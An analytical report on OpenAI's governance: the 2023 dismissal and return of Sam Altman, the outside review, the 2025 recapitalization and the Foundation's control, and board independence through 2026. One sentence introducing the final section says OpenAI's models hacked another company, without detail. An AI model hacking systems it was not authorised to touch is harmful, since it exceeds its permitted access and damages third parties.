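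The board could have prepared better without consulting widely. Consulting Microsoft or many employees would probably have alerted Altman, and Sutskever feared that he would then stop the process. But the directors needed the cooperation of only a few people to speak to more of those named in the memo, agree terms with a successor and write a fuller explanation before they acted. These steps would still have carried some risk of a leak, but they would have been less risky than trying to win over the staff and the main investor after the announcement.

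OpenAI has since become less dependent on Microsoft. GeekWire reports that the companies amended their partnership to let OpenAI offer its products through any cloud provider and to make Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive. One investor's offer might therefore matter less in another crisis. But employees' shares have become much more valuable, with Brockman's worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial.

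### The terms of Altman's return

The board that took over in late November 2023 consisted of Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, who stayed from the previous board. The directors who had voted to dismiss Altman quickly became a minority, as the table shows.

| Date | Directors of OpenAI's nonprofit | Directors who had voted to dismiss Altman |
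|---|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | Brockman (chair), Altman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 4 of 6 |
| After the dismissal | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 4 of 4 |
| After Altman's return | Taylor (chair), Summers, D'Angelo | 1 of 3 |
| From March 2024 | Taylor (chair), Summers, D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo, Altman | 1 of 7 |

Altman and Microsoft both took part in choosing these directors. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes a trial exhibit of text messages from 21 November, in which Altman discussed candidates with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. Nadella acknowledged objecting to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, an investor and longtime Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Desmond-Hellmann, the former chief executive of the Gates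 Foundation, who joined the board the following March. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of his suggestions had a background in safety, Nadella answered that he didn't think safety had been the problem. He wanted a board with enough "maturity" to keep OpenAI from blowing up.

A director who can be appointed only if the chief executive and the largest investor approve may feel indebted to both. Nadella testified that Altman's side had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them. The board was legally free to do so, but it was trying to stop its staff from leaving for Microsoft. According to Fortune (2023), investors led by Microsoft had pushed for both the new board and Altman's return.

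But Altman didn't get everything he wanted. He and Brockman lost their board seats, while D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that Summers was too "mercurial", and Altman replied that he would accept Summers to save the company. The board Altman returned to had committed to an independent review of his dismissal. Microsoft became only a non-voting observer.

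Musk's lawyer suggested that Altman had made removing the old board a condition of his return. Altman testified that he had been willing to come back only if some conditions changed, but he did not publicly list each demand. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, he thanked McCauley and Toner for working with him on the solution. That message doesn't show how freely they left, since people who give up board seats under threat of a company's collapse often agree to a polite announcement.

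### The outside review

Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the review. In December 2023 they chose the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a short summary in March 2024 but not the full report, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

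WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman led to his dismissal. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm considered the board's public statement an accurate account of the board's reasons, and Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith. But the firm criticized them for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It found that they had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company.

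The summary attributes the dismissal to this loss of trust and rules out concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances as causes. The directors complained that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, not that they had discovered a dangerous model. The memo's example of GPT-4 Turbo shows how being unable to rely on him could still affect safety.

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The second finding doesn't mean the dismissal was improper, because a board doesn't need to show that it had no choice. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify on nonprofit governance, told the jury that a board may properly discharge a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission, and that a failure to give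 the board complete and reliable information would be unacceptable. Neither WilmerHale's conclusion nor Schizer's testimony establishes that dismissing Altman was wise.

Readers can place only limited weight on the summary because the full report is unpublished. The two directors who supervised the review gained their seats through the settlement that restored Altman, although Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. Zilis testified that her greatest concern in the affair was the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened. In a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". The summary contains no finding on whether Altman had deceived them.

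After the review, the board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his seat. It also elected Desmond-Hellmann, the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman, and Fidji Simo, who then ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. It adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline could help with one of the old board's main problems by letting employees report concerns without going through management.

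### Removed overseers or a more competent board

On one reading, Altman and his supporters removed the people overseeing him. Three of the four directors who voted against him left, and he and his largest investor helped choose their successors. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". The board later gained some safety experience when Kolter, the safety committee's chair, joined it.

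On the other reading, a board that had lost the support of staff and investors was replaced by one that was better at its job. Criticism from people who had shared the old board's concerns supports this reading. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed, that the directors were inexperienced in board matters and that their legal advice "wasn't very good". Murati distrusted Altman in some respects, but she also distrusted the board's process. The new directors had led large organizations and sat on other boards, which is useful experience for replacing a chief executive without severely damaging the company.

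Both readings can be largely true. The old board's mistakes explain why it lost, but they don't show that its successors would be more willing to overrule Altman. Directors can have experience running companies without being independent of him. The board's legal power to dismiss him hadn't changed, but any director considering it after 2023 knew that hundreds of employees had threatened to leave the last time. That probably made Altman harder to remove in practice, whether or not anyone intended it.

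Records of the negotiations would help show whether Altman removed his overseers or the departing directors negotiated a reasonable handover. Evidence that Altman refused to return unless his critics left, and chose replacements for their loyalty, would favor the first view. Evidence that the departing directors picked Summers themselves and insisted on the review would favor the second. The messages with Microsoft give some support to each, because they show Altman screening candidates but also accepting a compromise he disliked. WilmerHale's full report could settle how well founded the original accusations were, which matters because replacing directors who were right about a serious problem is worse than replacing directors who were wrong.

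The new board's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its members' résumés. Delaying a product or refusing a deal over Altman's objections would be good evidence, as would proof that directors hear about major launches in advance. Taylor testified that Altman had been "forthright" with him and the other directors, and had recused himself from approving a deal with Reddit, in which Altman owned shares. But Altman stepped in to calm the negotiations when a lawsuit seemed possible. Taylor's praise could mean that Altman now keeps the board properly informed, or that its directors ask fewer difficult questions.

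Altman's board seat gives him one vote on whether he keeps his job, which is common for chief executives and far from a majority. Because he is a director, the others would have to discuss dismissing him in his absence, much as their predecessors did. For the dismissal to last, they would need a successor whom enough of the staff would follow.

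## Nonprofit control: OpenAI's for-profit conversion

OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman in 2023 because the nonprofit they ran controlled the company he led. In December 2024 the new board proposed to end that control. The board dropped that plan in May 2025, and in October OpenAI completed a recapitalization that exchanged its capped-profit interests for ordinary shares in a new company, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls that company, but in a narrower sense than before.

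### What it means to control a business

A nonprofit can control a business in at least four ways, and it can have one without the others.

It can choose the directors, although they also owe duties to the business and may come to share its managers' view of things.

Owning most of a company's value doesn't determine whether a nonprofit chooses its directors. A nonprofit could be entitled to nearly all of a company's profits and have no say in how the company earned them. Fortune (2026), however, took the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake to mean that it had "ceded 74% control".

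It can hold vetoes over listed decisions, such as a sale of the company.

The nonprofit can also write its purpose into the company's rules, so that the directors must serve the mission even when the nonprofit isn't monitoring them. This works only if someone can and will enforce the rules.

None of this is unusual in itself. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from the company's lawyers to California's attorney general, cites Mozilla as a precedent. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser and earns money from partners such as Google.

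### From charity to capped-profit company

OpenAI incorporated as a nonprofit in December 2015. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* recounts that OpenAI's stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, rather than to advance "the private gain of any person".

The founders expected donations to cover the costs, but the price of computing power soon made that unrealistic. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to the lawyers' letter.

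In 2019 the nonprofit's board created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with any excess going to the nonprofit. It negotiated caps for later rounds with each investor and expected them to be lower, but it has not disclosed them.

On paper, this structure gave the nonprofit strong control of all four kinds. Its board managed the company directly, so the nonprofit needed neither the power to appoint a separate board nor a list of vetoes. The nonprofit had a capped stake, received in exchange for assets, and a claim on everything above the other holders' caps. The company's duty to the mission took precedence over profit, and OpenAI told investors that it might never make a profit or might spend all its income on research. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the company, and those who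 did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

The nonprofit had also reserved the right to govern AGI, and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. OpenAI could therefore have built AGI and decided not to sell it, in which case, as Fortune (2024) noted, investors would have received none of the financial benefits.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

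By 2024 OpenAI wanted far more money than it had raised. Its lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because the company couldn't offer them traditional, easily understood equity. Those who did invest made their money conditional on changes to the company's structure. Funding that OpenAI raised in October 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion, would have become debt if the company did not convert. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, OpenAI might have had to repay a total of $26.6 billion, including later investment.

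These conditions help explain why OpenAI converted, but OpenAI itself agreed to them, under the board's authority, before any regulator had reviewed a conversion. After that, keeping the profit cap could have meant having to repay investors billions of dollars, which made it much harder for the directors to decide that the old structure served the mission better.

OpenAI (2024) published its plan on 27 December. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would receive shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said this would make the nonprofit sustainable and "equip each arm to do its part". The nonprofit would have become a wealthy charity with no more power over OpenAI than any other minority shareholder.

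Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, argued that a well-funded nonprofit did not justify letting the public benefit corporation become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He said the company's decisions about prices and safety measures would still affect the mission, and a charity that funded hospitals or schools would have no part in them. He also noted that OpenAI had not explained how it would distribute voting rights.

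Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and later hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. In February 2025 Elon Musk made a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit, which OpenAI dismissed as a sham. In April a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. *Not For Private Gain* argued that month that the nonprofit would breach its duty to its beneficiaries by giving up control.

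OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI's lawyers say the board decided after serious deliberation and consultation, including with both attorneys general. Both accounts could be true, but pressure from the attorneys general was probably decisive, because the board had published the opposite plan only four months earlier and Jennings and Bonta could have gone to court to stop it.

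The May plan still removed the profit caps. It also left open whether the company would have to put the mission first. In a follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the old company's operating agreement imposed this duty, but that the new company's directors, as directors of a PBC, would have it only if the certificate of incorporation included it. The attorneys general spent the next five months negotiating over this and other terms.

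### The settlement of October 2025

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. The Foundation then held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, and Bonta's office signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), promising not to object if the information OpenAI supplied was accurate and the financial terms were fair to the nonprofit. Neither attorney general endorsed the deal. The two documents impose similar conditions, some of which concern the Safety and Security Committee.

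OpenAI Group must have the same mission as the Foundation and publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will follow. A majority of its directors must be independent, although its own board decides who counts as independent. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and some of the Foundation's directors must be available twice a year. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on the different duties of each role. California also obtained a commitment to keep both headquarters in the state.

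The Foundation must give the California attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission, a material reduction in the rights of its Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a transaction at the Foundation's expense. The notice gives the state time to seek a court order before the change takes effect, but it isn't a veto. On the signature page, a deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company signed on the nonprofit's behalf, which gives some idea of how closely the two were connected.

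The table compares the nonprofit's position before the conversion, under the abandoned plan, and afterward.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of directors | Its own board managed the business | No special power | Appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them |
| Share of the value | Reported stake of about 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reported stake of about $30 billion and no claim above the caps | 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares |
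| Vetoes | Managed the business directly | Only those of a minority shareholder | Approval rights over listed decisions and over safety and security |
| Mission and profit | Mission came first in all decisions | Directors would balance the two | Mission alone counts on safety and security; directors balance the two elsewhere |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | Not mentioned | Not reserved |

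The Foundation kept a say over safety and the power to choose who runs the business. It gained a large holding of ordinary shares, which can fund grants much sooner than a claim on distant profits could. It gave up direct management, its claim on profit above the caps, its right to govern AGI, and the priority of the mission in decisions that don't concern safety or security.

The attorneys general have less reach over OpenAI's business because the nonprofit no longer manages it. But they now have regular meetings and specific promises to enforce, whereas before they had a general power to intervene. Not For Private Gain thought this could lead to more oversight in practice.

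### Whether other shareholders can override the Foundation

The California memorandum gives the Foundation "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It also gives the Foundation power to remove them, but without the word "sole". Obsolete reported that only the Foundation could appoint and remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

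This power would have been hard to use at first. If votes matched the holdings of October 2025, shareholders other than the Foundation had 74% of the votes. To reach two-thirds of the total without the Foundation, they would have needed about nine-tenths of their own votes. Microsoft could have stopped them by voting no, because shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation had only 47%. If new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake to 15%, the other shareholders would need a little under four-fifths of their votes.

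Shareholders who removed a director would not get to choose the replacement, because the Foundation fills every seat. They could still punish a director for putting the mission ahead of shareholder returns, which might make other directors more cautious. In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers promised that the nonprofit would be able to remove directors "at any time, for any reason". The final terms give it that power, but they also let other shareholders remove directors, which was not in the letter.

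Shareholders can't remove the Foundation's special rights by vote. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N shares, or to change its certificate or bylaws in a way that would "disproportionately and adversely" affect those shares. It also needs approval to create most other shares that vote on directors. It can issue Class B shares in an acquisition without that approval, which could dilute the Foundation's ordinary votes but wouldn't affect its power to appoint directors.

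However, the Foundation's approval rights last only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and the memorandum lets its board decide whether to give those shares up. Almost everyone on that board also sits on OpenAI Group's board, so the decision to end these rights would rest largely with the directors they are meant to constrain. The attorney general would probably receive notice, since giving up the shares would amount to a change of control. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner.

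The conversion also changed how OpenAI can dismiss its chief executive. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which describes an analysis by Musk's expert witness, David Schizer. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

The two-thirds requirement is close to the earlier majority requirement in the number of votes needed. The nonprofit had nine directors at the time of the recapitalization, including Altman. A majority was five, so if Altman voted to keep his job, five of the other eight had to vote against him. Zico Kolter does not sit on OpenAI Group's board, which left seven nonemployee directors there. Two-thirds of seven, rounded up, is also five. Removing him therefore still required five votes, but from seven people instead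 of eight, and Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, lost his vote.

The effect of the 2025 rule depends on how many employees are on the board. Under the rule, two of the three independent directors could have dismissed Altman in November 2023 without Sutskever's support. With Altman as the only employee on the board, the rule entrenches him slightly. The Foundation could get around it by replacing OpenAI Group's directors until two-thirds of them agreed, though that would take longer and give Altman more warning.

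### What the nonprofit lost with the profit cap

The value of the cap depended on how successful OpenAI became. Because OpenAI never disclosed most of the caps, a calculation has to use invented figures. This example assumes that investors and employees could together receive at most $500 billion, based on an average cap of ten times on $50 billion of investment, and that the nonprofit was paid only after everyone else had reached their caps. It also assumes that total profit would be the same under either structure, and it ignores the nonprofit's small capped stake, taxes, later dilution and the warrant.

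| Total profit paid out | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of ordinary shares |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $0 | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

If OpenAI makes $5 trillion in profit, the conversion moves $3.2 trillion from the nonprofit to investors and employees. The nonprofit gets the same amount under either structure if profit is about $676 billion. Below that, it gets more from ordinary shares, because under the caps it would be paid last and might get nothing.

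OpenAI would dispute the assumption of equal profit, since the company might have earned less if the caps had scared off investors. In the $5 trillion case, the Foundation would get $1.3 trillion after the conversion, the same amount the nonprofit would have received under the caps if OpenAI had earned $1.8 trillion. Switching to ordinary shares would therefore have to nearly triple the company's profit for the Foundation to break even.

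The Foundation's warrant recovers some of the difference. If OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, the Foundation receives additional shares, and the number increases the further the price rises past that point. OpenAI has called the extra equity "significant" without giving a number. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that the shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a valuation of $5 trillion. Even that would probably cover only a small part of the loss in the example. Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that a reward for rapid growth could bias the Foundation against slowing down a dangerous model.

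In a more extreme case, Obsolete valued OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, using economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI might be worth. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of this and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority. A 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion. These figures are highly speculative, but OpenAI had designed the cap for such cases. When it introduced the cap, Greg Brockman wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would return to the world.

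Altman said in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AGI, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition does make enormous profits less likely, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI had to remove a cap that would then rarely apply. Obsolete argues that investors would fight a cap only if they saw a real chance of reaching it. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because later investors probably had much lower caps than the first ones, and ordinary shares are easier to value, sell and list on a stock exchange.

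The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that control of the company was by itself worth 20% to 40% of it, before counting the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps. On that view, the Foundation's 26% stake was far too small. The strength of this argument depends on how much control the Foundation gave up, since it shouldn't be paid for control it kept.

### The mission and the word "safely"

OpenAI has not published a definition of "safety and security", so it isn't clear which decisions require OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission.

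Suppose, for example, that a state legislature considered a law that would make AI safer but cost OpenAI money. The old operating agreement required the company to put the mission first when deciding whether to oppose the law. If OpenAI now treats lobbying as an ordinary business matter, its directors may also weigh the cost to shareholders. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the attorneys general had not explicitly extended the mission's priority to lobbying and other decisions where commercial interests might conflict with it.

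OpenAI's nonprofit also changed the wording of its mission in its tax filings. Earlier filings described the aim as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need for financial return. In a later filing, the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and both "safely" and the reference to financial return are gone. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit governance at Tufts University, wrote in an article republished by Fortune that the changes signal that profit has become "a higher priority than the safety of its products".

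OpenAI says its mission hasn't changed. In May 2025, before this criticism, its lawyers wrote to Bonta that the mission had been to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and would stay the same after the recapitalization. The OpenAI Charter used that wording long before the tax filings did, which supports the company's account. The omission matters less than it might seem, because the nonprofit is bound by the mission in its certificate of incorporation, which a tax filing only describes. OpenAI Group's certificate also contains a safety duty that is much more specific than the word "safely". But people who read only the tax filings would no longer learn that OpenAI had once promised not to let the need for profit constrain it.

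### Whether the conversion served the mission

OpenAI argues that without the conversion it could fall behind its competitors. In May 2025 its lawyers pointed out that Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, and that Meta and Google planned to spend as much as $65 billion and $75 billion, respectively, on AI that year. If OpenAI couldn't compete with them for computing power and researchers, it argued, AGI might end up with companies that had no charitable mission. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also argued that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation can give away. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion, initially to health research and technical work on making AI's risks manageable.

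The economist Luigi Zingales had argued that a cap of 100 times an investment hardly limits a company's ability to raise money, and that the real purpose of the conversion was to escape the duty to use AI for humanity's benefit. His argument is weaker for later investors, whose caps OpenAI had expected to be lower, and it doesn't account for investors who made their funding conditional on changing the caps. But OpenAI raised billions of dollars while the caps were in force, though only by promising to change them. Nobody knows how much it could have raised if it had refused to change them, but it might have raised less money on worse terms and still remained a leading developer.

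Even if OpenAI needed ordinary shares to raise money, that wouldn't explain every other change. The company could have issued them and still required its directors to put the mission first in all decisions, although investors might have objected. The December 2024 plan, which OpenAI later abandoned, seems to have gone further than the financing required, since OpenAI kept its investors after it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. SoftBank, for example, approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment around the time the recapitalization closed.

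Not For Private Gain judged the result "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the first plan. It attributed most of the improvement to the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions and the Foundation's power to halt a model's release. It saw less value in the power to appoint directors, because nearly the same people sat on both boards. The group warned that the Foundation's power to hire and fire those people would mean very little if they were loyal mainly to the business.

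Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* similarly found that the outcome was, on paper, close to the earlier position, but said the directors "largely defer to Altman". Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Obsolete, thought the overlap was less damaging than it looked, because the attorneys general can still enforce the Foundation directors' duty to the mission.

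The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen rejected the arrangement altogether. Before the recapitalization, its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had plainly functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, and urged both attorneys general to reject a plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. After the deal closed, the group's Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

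The dismissal of Altman in 2023 is the clearest counterexample, but its quick reversal also supports Weissman's suspicion that the formal power is hard to use. His evidence supports a stronger criticism of the Foundation's directors than of its legal rights, since other directors could use the same rights differently. Kolter later testified that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, which suggests that the rights have had at least some effect.

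The Foundation's power might also protect OpenAI's leaders. Not For Private Gain cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk, and that companies often use such rights to entrench their founders. The Foundation's power to appoint OpenAI Group's board is a check on Altman if the Foundation's directors are independent of him, but if they defer to him, it mainly prevents Microsoft and other large shareholders from installing a board that would replace him.

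## Independence and enforcement: OpenAI's first year under the new structure

The Foundation's power over OpenAI Group's board restrains OpenAI's leaders only if the Foundation's directors are willing to use it. That depends partly on how independent they are and partly on whether anyone could sue them for doing nothing. In the new structure's first year, which ended in October 2026, the boards gained three members, a trial exposed directors' business interests, and OpenAI's models hacked another company.

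### Three meanings of independence

"Independent director" can mean a director who does not work for the company. Employment is easy to check, and it matters because a director who works for the chief executive may have to vote on whether to dismiss them.

"Independent director" can also mean a director with no financial interest in the board's decisions. Directors who own the company's shares have such an interest, as do those who run one of its suppliers or customers. These ties are harder to judge because they vary so much in size. The head of a bank whose staff use ChatGPT would lose little if OpenAI delayed a model, while a large investor in a chip company could lose a lot if OpenAI bought fewer chips.

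When one board oversees another, independence can also mean not sitting on the board being overseen. A Foundation director who approved a decision as a member of OpenAI Group's board would be reviewing their own work if the Foundation later examined it.

The memorandum signed by the California Attorney General uses all three meanings, but in different places. OpenAI Group's board must have a majority of directors who are not employees or managers and who have no "relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The board itself decides who meets the second condition. A separate clause requires the Foundation to have two directors who do not sit on OpenAI Group's board. The memorandum sets no financial test for serving on the Foundation's board.

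The table applies each meaning to the Foundation's eleven directors as of late 2026. The information on business ties comes mainly from the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website that graded OpenAI around the first anniversary of the memorandum, and from Not For Private Gain. A dash means the report card names no tie, though the director may still have one.

| Director | Works for OpenAI? | Reported business tie | On OpenAI Group's board? |
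|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair of both boards) | No | Runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner | Yes |
| Sam Altman | Yes, as chief executive | Stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | No | Owns equity in Cerebras, an OpenAI supplier | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | No | – | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | No | – | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | No | – | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | No | – | Yes |
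| David Vélez | No | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer | Yes |
| Robin Vince | No | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | No | – | No |
| Paul Christiano | No, but led alignment research there until 2021 | – | No |

Whether OpenAI Group has the independent majority it promised depends on how its board defines independence. Eight of its nine directors don't work for OpenAI. If every business tie in the table disqualified a director, only four of the nine would be independent, and the company would breach the memorandum. OpenAI listed both Taylor and D'Angelo as independent in June 2026, so it evidently doesn't treat their ties as disqualifying. Not For Private Gain asked the company to publish the standard its board applies.

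A strict standard that ruled out every tie to the AI industry would exclude many of the people who understand the industry well enough to oversee OpenAI, since they have often invested or worked in it. But the memorandum's phrase, "could compromise", sets a low bar for disqualification, and the board that applies it has an obvious reason to set the bar higher.

### Changes to the boards

Obsolete listed Larry Summers among the Foundation's nine directors at the time of the recapitalization in October 2025. By June 2026, OpenAI's list no longer included him. Taylor and D'Angelo are now the only directors left from the three-person board that took over when Altman returned in 2023.

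On 21 July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Vélez and Vince would join both boards. Vélez founded Nubank, the largest digital bank in Latin America, and Vince runs BNY, an American bank that holds and administers other institutions' assets. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) interpreted the appointments as preparation for OpenAI's possible stock market listing. On that reading they would be routine, since a company about to sell shares to the public needs directors who understand financial reporting and regulation. Because both directors joined both boards, the appointments did not reduce the overlap between them.

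The appointments also raised the number of votes needed to dismiss Altman from four to six. The October 2025 bylaws require two-thirds of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors to agree, and the appointments increased their number to eight from the six who remained after Summers left. Three directors can block a dismissal in either case, so the expansion by itself barely entrenches him. It would entrench him if Vélez and Vince both turned out to be reliable supporters, because he would need only one of the other six directors to keep his job, instead of three.

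Christiano joined the Foundation's board on 9 September. He also joined the Foundation's safety committee, but not OpenAI Group's board. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests.

The memorandum gave the Foundation one year from the recapitalization, until 28 October 2026, to have a second director who served only on its own board, and Christiano's appointment met that deadline. The Delaware Department of Justice described the same commitment as "at least two directors", including the safety committee's chair, and Christiano clearly satisfies that wording. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP stands for the nonprofit). The more natural reading is that the person must be a director when the deadline arrives, but someone could argue that it meant a person who was already a director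 in October 2025. That person would have had to give up a seat on OpenAI Group's board, whereas appointing a newcomer leaves every overlapping director on both boards.

The share of Foundation directors who also sit on OpenAI Group's board fell slightly, from eight of nine to nine of eleven. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, replacing OpenAI Group's directors takes six votes. Kolter and Christiano, the two Foundation directors who don't sit on the Group's board, would need support from four who do.

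Christiano's views make him less likely to simply defer to management. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of humans irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

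He also remained a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and all matters related to OpenAI. The recusal addresses the most direct conflict of interest, but it also means that his help with evaluations goes to OpenAI's safety committee instead of the government.

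### The same people with different duties

The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) that a director of both a parent company and its subsidiary owes the full duty to each. Taylor and the other eight directors who sit on both boards therefore owe the Foundation full loyalty to its mission, even though at OpenAI Group they must weigh that mission against investors' returns in most decisions.

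The two duties often lead to the same vote, but they can conflict over money. For example, OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not clarified whether its own contribution would be newly issued shares or existing ones, which could include the Foundation's. If OpenAI Group issued new shares, every shareholder's stake would shrink slightly, and the Foundation's would fall from 26% to 24.7%. If the Foundation supplied all the shares, its stake would fall to 21% and the other investors would lose nothing. Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's stake is worth close to $200 billion. At that valuation, the difference between the two options is worth about $28 billion to the Foundation. The same nine people would have to consider this question for both the Foundation and a company whose other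 shareholders have the opposite interest.

A less dramatic conflict could arise whenever the Foundation asks OpenAI Group for staff or computing power. The Foundation's board has the final word in such disputes, but someone must first argue the Foundation's side, and nearly everyone who could do so also has to consider the company's budget.

The overlap's one real advantage is that directors who also sit on OpenAI Group's board should know much more about the business than the 2023 board did. But a director can get that information without a vote on OpenAI Group's board. The memorandum entitles Kolter, as chair of the safety committee, to attend all of OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings and to receive the information its directors receive. Christiano also attends board meetings as a non-voting observer, which the memorandum did not require. Both men should hear most of what the nine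 dual directors hear, without owing duties to OpenAI Group's shareholders.

The memorandum's main remedy for divided loyalty is annual training on the two sets of duties. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training, so a company employee helps teach the Foundation's directors how to oversee the company. Training can remind directors which role they are in, but it does much less for those who find one role more attractive. Nonprofit law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

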